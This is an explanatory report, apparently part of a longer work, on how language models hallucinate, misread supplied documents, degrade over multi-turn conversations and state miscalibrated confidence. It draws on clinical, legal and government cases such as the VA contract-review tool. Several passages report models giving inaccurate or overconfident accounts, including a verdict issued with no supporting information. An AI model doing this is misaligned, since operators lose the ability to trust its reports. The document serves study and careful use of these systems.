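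The test is also of little use for judging tools that look up each answer, because it forbids search. Its questions are meant to find the limits of a model's knowledge, so the rates are much higher than they would be for routine requests. In the first round, models from three companies led across the six subject areas, so the best model overall may be a poor choice for law or medicine. Developers could train their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public, but this problem seems minor, because average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

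### From single facts to whole documents

Professionals rarely ask for one fact at a time. If each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being false and errors are independent, a report of 100 claims has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of containing at least one false claim. At 0.1% per claim the chance is still about 10%. To bring it down to 5%, the model could make only about one error in every 2,000 claims.

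Real errors cluster, as when a model confuses two patients and then gets several details wrong. If errors always came in groups of five and still averaged one per report, only about 18% of reports would contain any, but each of those would have at least five.

The *GPT-5 System Card* reports hallucination rates that vary with whether one counts claims or responses, and with which errors count. OpenAI used another model with web access to identify and check the factual claims in GPT-5's responses. It found major or minor errors in 4.5% of claims from the reasoning version, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of the reasoning version's responses, compared with 22% of o3's. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checker on 75% of the claims they assessed, but OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the checker tended to find more real errors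 than the humans did. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of its current products.

### Clinical notes and summaries

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports the largest detailed count of errors in such notes. Clinicians compared 450 generated notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The clinicians rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and the clinicians rated about 17% of these omissions as major.

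With a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence and an average of 29 sentences per note, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent. Whether or not they were, there was about one major hallucinated sentence for every five notes.

These figures pool results from 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, some much better than others, so they aren't the error rate of a product in use. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells this kind of software. Asgari and colleagues also count a sentence that reverses what the patient said as a hallucination, but in this report it is a context misreading.

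Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits and had physicians review the summaries. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. Hallucinations appeared in 42%, and 47% omitted clinically relevant information. The reviewers thought most of the errors had little potential for harm, but a few were serious.

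Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 0.42 hallucinated sentences each, so the share of faulty notes could be close to the other study's 42%. The 42% and the 1.47% therefore do not show that one system was almost thirty times worse than the other. Both studies used models far behind those of late 2026, and newer models may well do better. A hospital that wants to know by how much would need to repeat the sentence-level check on its own notes.

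### Legal research tools

Early studies tested chatbots on legal questions without giving them access to a legal database. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models specific, checkable questions about American federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. None of those models is current, but the study helps explain why courts soon had to deal with lawyers who filed invented citations.

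Legal publishers responded with tools that search a database of real cases before answering, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim in 2024 with about 200 questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%.

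Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had equal scores, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately because most of its answers were incomplete. Among the complete answers, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was hallucinated, compared with nearly one in two from Ask Practical Law AI.

These products have changed since, so their 2024 rates are out of date. Artificial Analysis also runs a newer test, Harvey LAB-AA, in which models carry out 120 legal tasks from 24 practice areas. In its latest version, a panel of three judges checks every document the model produces against the source files. Work that meets every other requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This is closer to legal practice than answering a list of questions, since a brief with one invented case may be worse than useless.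 But the test's score measures successful work rather than the rate of hallucination, because a model can also fail by leaving something out.

Live in the Future repeats a vendor's claims that the best models hallucinate at a rate of 18.7% on legal questions and 15.6% on medical ones. It doesn't report what the questions were, who graded the answers or whether the models could search, so the figures deserve little weight and an operator can't apply them to any particular tool.

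### What search and citations fix

Retrieval reduces hallucination by putting the needed facts into the context, but doesn't eliminate it. In Magesh and colleagues' study, the hallucination rate was 43% for GPT-4 alone and between 17% and 33% for the legal tools that used retrieval. The difference only roughly measures the effect of retrieval, because the tools may also have used different models and instructions.

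Many of the remaining errors came from real documents. A search can return a case from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a later court has overruled. One of the tools answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The case behind that standard exists, so a lawyer who checked only for invented citations would have missed the error.

Citations make checking easier, but someone still has to open the source and compare it with the claim. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, measured how often the sources LLMs cite support their statements. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the link next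 to it can make the operator more confident than the source justifies.

A claim can also be wrong even when every number behind it is real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and published the results as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Gemini once answered 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. Both figures would have checked out and the subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

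### Asking more than once

A different approach is to ask the same question several times, because a model with little basis for an answer will often give different ones. When Full Fact tested chatbots by asking when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

Comparing the words alone isn't enough, since "Paris" and "It's the French capital" look different but may mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. Their method has three steps:

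1. The model generates several answers to one question.
2. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The method calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If *pₖ* is the probability of group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.

When ten answers all have the same meaning, *H* is 0. When five share one meaning, three share a second and two share a third, *H* is about 1.03. A system can warn the operator or decline to answer when *H* is above a chosen limit.

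Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning gave 69%. So the method is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but on its own it would miss many errors. It also multiplies the computation by the number of answers generated per question. The models in that study are now old, but Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard, a simpler version of the same idea, also helped the newer models they tested when errors carried a 1-point penalty.

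Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't catch an error it makes every time. Several chatbots in Full Fact's test gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, which had been out of date since June 2025. If a model repeats an outdated figure in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero. Ten answers that all drew on one misleading document would also agree, but this would show only that the model reads the document the same way each time.

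## Misreading the information supplied

Giving a model the right document prevents many hallucinations, but it doesn't prevent context misreading, in which the output misstates, leaves out or misapplies what the document says. For example, a summary might turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain", omit a drug allergy, or apply a children's dose to an adult.

A wrong answer that looks like a misreading can instead come from hallucination, from bad data (such as the outdated map data reported in the Minab strike), or from a poorly posed question. "What dose is she on?" is poorly posed if the patient takes four drugs, because it has more than one reasonable answer.

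One can tell misreading, hallucination and faulty input apart by asking how a careful person would have answered with only the same question and material. If they would have answered correctly, the model misread its context. If they would have said the answer wasn't in the material, but the model gave one anyway, it hallucinated. If they would have made the same mistake, the fault lies in the data or the question.

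| Output | A misreading if | Something else if |
|---|---|---|
| "History of seizures" | the note says "no history of seizures" | the note doesn't mention seizures (hallucination) or wrongly records them (bad data) |
| "Convoys may use the northern road" | the context holds Monday's order opening the road and Wednesday's order closing it | nobody filed Wednesday's order (bad data), or the search returned only Monday's (missing context) |
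| "Maria Lopez, 71, takes warfarin" | the context holds records of two women with that name, and only the 34-year-old takes warfarin | the records give no ages or other identifiers, so nobody could separate the two (bad data) |
| "The applicant must repay the grant" | the repayment rule covers only companies, and the applicant is a private person | the question left out who the applicant was (poorly posed question) |

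The Lopez case is the closest to hallucination because neither record contains the statement. It still counts as a misreading because every part of the statement comes from the context, and the model joined the parts incorrectly. Wednesday's order exists but is missing from the context, and the operator may assume that the model has it. In that case the model has misread nothing, but the operator gets the same wrong answer.

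### Position in a long input

The best-known misreading effect is "lost in the middle", which Liu and colleagues named in 2023. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), they found that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, and much worse when it was in the middle. Other testers hid one sentence in a long text and asked models to find it. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 recalled only 27% of such sentences, but later models mostly solved this kind of test. Claude 3 Opus scored above 99%, and OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-4.1 wherever the sentence was placed in an input of a million tokens.

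Models can find a sentence in a long text more easily than they can work with it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a school maths problem placed either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. The other text was maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but 8% of those in the middle. With unrelated prose, it did no worse in the middle than at the end.

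The four newest models in the test, all from Chinese developers, did better with worked solutions but not with unanswered problems.

| Model | Among worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end → middle | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end → middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

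The last column needs some caution. In a context full of unanswered problems, a model may fail because it is unclear which one to solve, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this narrower explanation might fit. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so a single percentage can be off by up to 14 points. On multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did 6 to 40 points worse in the middle, but only one drop was statistically significant.

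"Lost in the middle" no longer holds as a general rule about language models. The literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the effect varies with the model, the length and the task, and that one 2025 study found it marginal in practical retrieval systems. It can still be severe for some models when the surrounding text resembles the relevant passage.

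Theorists disagree about what causes the dip. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture, so it is present before any training, and reports that it deepened over the first 100 training steps. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces it to the training tasks. Training on tasks that need information from far back makes a model favour the beginning of the input, training on tasks that need recent information makes it favour the end, and training on both makes it neglect the middle. Both explanations could be partly right, but, at least for simple look-ups, the near-perfect scores on hidden-sentence tests are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the effect is a "structural inevitability".

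### Similar passages

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' wrong answers with the correct answers to surrounding problems. Among the first five models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the context matched one of those correct answers, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Much of the 22% is probably coincidence, since the answers tend to be small whole numbers.

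Professional files are full of this kind of material. A patient's record may hold thirty potassium readings, and a procurement file may hold six versions of one contract. A value taken from the wrong row would still have the right unit and a believable size. The experiment used school maths, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen with real records.

### Length by itself

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed distractions in stages to test whether long inputs hurt performance only because they contain more distractions. They put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. They separately checked whether the model could recite the facts word for word.

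Du and colleagues added essays as filler to 1,000 multiple-choice problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited the facts perfectly for 970 of the problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the essays with blank spaces. They then blocked the model from using the filler at all, which left only the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%.

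This is good evidence that a model can find the right passage and still fail to use it, but weaker evidence about the best current systems. Among the larger commercial models, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths with 30,000 blank spaces and no points on the adding task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

### When the document contradicts the training

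The answer a model learned in training may be older than the one in the document, or differ from it in some other way. Suppose a hospital changes a dosing guideline after the model was trained. The doctor needs the new dose, but the old one may appear thousands of times in the training text.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that studies seem to disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In a 2021 experiment that swapped one name for another in a passage, models gave the answer from their training 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment that used fluently written passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with a swapped name can read oddly. That is plausible, but the gap may also reflect differences between the models, which were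 three years apart.

A model can also make a mistake by following the passage. *Three Regimes* cites a result from Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that required its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contrary claim.

*Task Matters* (2025) tests how models handle statements that contradict their existing knowledge. Researchers first ask the model the same question in several wordings, and count an answer as existing knowledge only if it stays the same each time. Without this check, a wrong answer in the later tasks could mean only that the model lacked the right answer from the start. They then generate statements that contradict the model's answer to different degrees, and set tasks that require the statement, the model's knowledge or both.

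Neither habit is always safe, because a model that always follows its documents will repeat a false one, and a model that relies on its training will misreport a new rule. Developers also can't easily adjust the balance by changing the model's internal components. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which some of the components that favour one source or the other switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. It also lists conflicts between two documents as a separate type. The two convoy orders are an example, and the model's own knowledge can't help resolve them.

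### One false detail in a clinical case

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 short clinical cases and put one invented detail in each. According to HealthDay, a health news service, these details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The software vendor Respan reports that the average was 65.9% and fell to 44.2% when the researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt. Making the models' choice of words less random didn't help.

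The researchers call these errors hallucinations, but they have features of both hallucination and misreading. The invented test was in the context, so a model that only repeats "serum neurostatin was raised" has copied bad data accurately. If the model also explains which disease a raised neurostatin level indicates, that explanation is a hallucination because nothing supports it. The failure also resembles a misreading, because the model treated a suspect line in the case as established, where a careful doctor would have asked what neurostatin is.

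The same group tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). According to another vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, GPT-5 elaborated on the false detail in 65% of cases by default and in 7.67% with the caution. Respan reports a default rate of 53% for GPT-4o. If the vendors copied these figures correctly, GPT-5 without the caution did worse than GPT-4o and about as badly as the six older models on average. With the caution, it did far better than those six. This fits the earlier finding that one sentence about scoring could greatly change how often GPT-5-mini abstained. Results in a hospital may therefore depend on whether someone remembered to include the caution.

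For a larger study, the Mount Sinai group inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, among other material, and ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 models. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HealthExec that a claim's wording mattered more than whether it was correct (*Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*). A false recommendation is harder to guard against than neurostatin because the drug may be real and only its use in this patient wrong.

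### Facts that arrive one message at a time

Operators often start without all the facts. A doctor adds test results when they arrive, and an analyst thinks of another constraint after reading the first answer. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects accuracy. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A second model simulated the user and supplied at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

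Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on turning requests into software commands. Models that received all the pieces in one bulleted list kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions hadn't lost any important information.

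In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will output three hours. The next message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even when later messages contradict it. The two reasoning models in the study did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

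The models mainly became less consistent. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. An operator who gets good answers in a few trials therefore knows little about how well the system will perform in the next conversation.

The simulated users never objected to a wrong assumption, though a real expert might. But they always supplied every fact in the end, which real users often don't. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones.

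Later work mostly supports these findings. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used conversations built from real patients' questions and scored each reply out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and Claude Haiku's fell 25 points by the third. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to about 9 over the same three questions. Part of the drop may come from follow-up questions being harder than opening ones, rather than from the conversation itself. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method gave worse answers on average when the question arrived in pieces, and the method that was best with complete questions lost the most.

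Some evidence also suggests that stronger models cope better. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether seven models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as its state changed. GPT-5 was nearly stable, and used the right evidence in all three states for 76 of 100 questions. Smaller open models varied much more. Deep into a long conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 26 questions that it got right again after the software compacted the history. The study tested whether models could recall old evidence, not whether they could revise an early answer, so it doesn't overturn Laban and Hayashi's results.

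### Text that never reaches the model

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had 30 days to review its contracts under an order from President Trump. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote an AI tool for the review on his second day there. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

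ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) and a companion article examine the tool's code and prompts. The code passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract to the model. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, although it would be nearer 1,700 in ordinary English. The limit applied both when the tool extracted details such as the contract's value and when it decided whether the contract was “munchable”. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

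The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica says the tool "hallucinated" these values, but its reporting describes several different failures.

| What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The model returned an irrelevant number from the page as the contract's value | Context misreading |
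| The tool received an outdated version of a contract | Bad data |
| The prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits" | Poorly posed question |
| The code dropped everything after 10,000 characters | Missing context |
| The model marked every field "not found" but still called the contract munchable | Hallucination |

The last row refers to a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had no information to go on and justified its verdict by "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", whereas a careful clerk would have asked for the contract.

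It isn't clear how much harm the errors did. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but that doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". The VA said its employees review each decision several times. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts and, ProPublica reported, found significant errors in the VA's own lists, so outsiders have trouble checking either side's account.

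A newer model would remove the 10,000-character limit, but other systems cut text for other reasons. A search program returns only its top few passages, and when a long conversation outgrows the context, the software drops or condenses the oldest messages. The operator sees the complete document on the screen, or remembers giving the instruction, and has no reason to suspect that the model does not have it.

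### Why reviewers miss it

A reviewer who only confirms that a cited document exists can catch an invented document but not a misreading of a real one. If the system has merged two people's records, a reviewer can miss the error even when checking the contents. Searches for "Maria Lopez, 71" and "takes warfarin" will both succeed, and the reviewer will see the mistake only by noticing that the results are in different files.

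An omission gives the reviewer nothing to look up. If a one-page summary of a 200-page file makes 20 claims, each with a page reference, the reviewer can check them with 20 look-ups. Checking for omissions means reading all 200 pages, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Automatic checkers that compare each claim in the output with the source also miss omissions, since they start from the output. Yet omissions are common. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, the omission rate was more than twice the hallucination rate.

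### Remedies

Most of the tested remedies make the input shorter or restate the important parts. Du and colleagues had the model quote the relevant passages, then answer from those quotations in a new prompt without the long document. Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user repeat all the facts, either once at the end or in every message. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, limited how much text Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle.

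| Remedy and test | Without → with |
|---|---|
| Quote first, then answer: Mistral 7B, school maths, about 26,000 tokens (Du and colleagues) | 35.5% → 66.7% |
| Quote first, then answer: GPT-4o, questions on several documents, 32,000 tokens (Du and colleagues) | 68.4% → 72.4% |
| Repeat all facts in a final message: GPT-4o (Laban and Hayashi) | 59.1 → 76.6 |
| Repeat all facts so far in every message: GPT-4o (Laban and Hayashi) | 59.1 → 65.3 |
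| Cut the token limit from 30,000 to 10,000: Claude Sonnet 4 (*FronTalk*) | 42.0 → 47.8 |

Quoting first helped the small model most, since its performance had dropped the most. The method works only if the model quotes every relevant passage. If it quotes Monday's order but skips Wednesday's, the second step can't recover the closure. Du and colleagues warn that when quoting failed in weaker models, the results were worse than with no remedy. Quoting also helps operators, who can check a quotation against the original faster than a paraphrase.

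Repeating the facts recovered only part of the performance lost in conversation. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received everything in one message, and its score with the final recap was still about 16 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.1 in a single turn, far above its best result in conversation. Lowering the randomness of the output, a common suggestion, made GPT-4o only slightly more consistent in conversation and GPT-4o-mini no more consistent. The better course is to collect the facts, open a new conversation and give them all in one list. The operator must first know that the facts are complete, and in an emergency they may not be.

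Repeating the important passage at the end of the input is a simple, partial fix for errors caused by its position. When Zhang and colleagues put a second copy of the maths problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal score. At 64,000 tokens, only two of the four models they retested came that close. The researchers don't recommend repetition as a general cure, and it requires knowing in advance which passage matters, though the question itself is usually easy to put last.

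Another approach is to check whether the context is sufficient before answering. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions this way and found that models were more accurate when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they abstained more often but still gave wrong answers in many cases. An answer therefore doesn't show that the model had enough context, so the check has to be a separate step.

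Parts of that step don't need AI. The VA tool already recorded "not found" for missing details, so a simple rule could have withheld its verdict on the ceiling lifts and sent the contract to a person. The code could also have warned the reader when a contract exceeded the 10,000-character limit and the model had seen only the opening. Nobody appears to have tested such rules on the VA's contracts. They would not have helped with a missing document, because a program that inspects only the context can't detect that Wednesday's order exists elsewhere.

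## Confidence: what the model expresses and what the user infers

Few operators have time to check every claim in a model's output, so they check some and accept the rest, often based on how sure the answer sounds. That makes sense only if sure-sounding answers are right more often. "Confidence" can mean four different things here.

| Quantity | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
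| Internal probability | The probability the model assigns to its answer | They read it from the model's token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The certainty in the model's wording, such as "90% sure" or "probably" | They ask the model for a number or classify its wording |
| Confidence in the answer | How likely the user thinks the answer is to be right | They ask the user for an estimate |
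| Self-confidence | How well the user thinks they did with the model's help | They ask the user to guess their score and compare it with the real one |

The model's internal probability, the confidence it expresses, the user's confidence in the finding and the user's confidence in their own work can all differ. In a case like the Chinese ship, a model might assign "nuclear parts" an internal probability of 55% but state without qualification that the ship was carrying them. An analyst who read this might be 90% sure of the finding and, after writing it up in a tidy report, even more sure that they had done good work.

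The model's internal probability for a claim takes some work to extract, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. For multiple-choice questions, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Chatbots don't usually show users these probabilities. The model generates its stated confidence like any other text, so the "90" in "I'm 90% sure" need not match the internal probability.

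### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right. Its confidence in those answers was 30 percentage points too high. This is unlikely to be chance, because a calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time. An operator who believed the 90% would put the chance of error at 10% when it was closer to 40%, and would skip checks that were worth making.

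The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Suppose a model gave ten answers at a confidence level where the gap was 0.30, and ten more at 60% confidence, of which six were right. The gap for the second ten would be zero, and the overall error would be (10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0)/20 = 0.15.

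Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The ten answers at 90% score

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33.

If the model had stated 60% for all ten, it would have scored 0.24.

But if a model states 60% every time, its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it by the AUC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one (about 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.5 for chance). Discrimination helps an operator decide which answers to check first, while calibration helps them decide whether an answer needs checking.

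### How well current models' confidence tracks accuracy

Some of the newest models are still clearly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On the version of the test with buried evidence, it gave 118 of its 123 answers at least 90% confidence, and about 22 of those were wrong. Only one of the other five was right. Low confidence was therefore a good warning, but it appeared on only about 4 of 26 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

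*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider comparison, testing 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Some questions had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how much reasoning it did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did worst, at 0.367. It stated confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly all its answers.

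ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in question are tied at 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that lost to a random guesser are better evidence that a reasonably accurate model can be badly calibrated. The human comparison, a Brier score of 0.105, comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is little more than an anecdote.

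The same stated confidence can mean different things from different models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 percentage point, Claude by 5 and Gemini by 12. Accepting only answers given with top confidence would have worked well with GPT-5.2 and much less well with Gemini.

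Models can also estimate their chances on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, so they were somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. An AUC can't show whether the estimates were too high overall, since halving them all would leave it unchanged.

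### How training changes calibration

Training for helpfulness can make a model's confidence less reliable. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning (which uses example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's ratings), two common kinds of post-training, damage this calibration even when they improve accuracy. The paper also cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

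*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. The models were already overconfident on maths, with calibration errors above 0.3, and the training made them more so. As with guessing, the reason may be that the reward penalises a confident error no more than a hesitant one, and so does nothing to keep confidence in line with accuracy.

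The damage was reversible in at least one small model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained separate copies on the same data with different methods. The copy that learned from correct example answers reached a calibration error of 0.034. The copy that received more reinforcement learning reached 0.135, slightly better than before, but the paper attributes this to higher accuracy and says the underlying calibration problem remained. Post-training therefore doesn't have to ruin calibration, although this result from a four-billion-parameter model may not hold for the largest models.

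### What models know and what people think they know

A well-calibrated internal probability helps the operator only if it affects what they read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches users. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' internal probabilities.

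| Model | AUC of the internal probability | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were better at judging the answers.

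The study's design may partly explain the overestimation. The researchers chose questions to cover high and low internal probabilities roughly evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on ordinary questions would guess too high. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because a person could guess too high on every question and still rate the right answers above the wrong ones.

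In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest responses had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

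Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's internal probability warrants. The first is that people who rate answers in training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to produce them. The second is that the model bases its explanation on the answer it has already generated, so the explanation is likely to support that answer even if another option was almost as probable. This would make the answer seem more certain than it was.

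### What hedged wording does

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence was lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure" for all three models.

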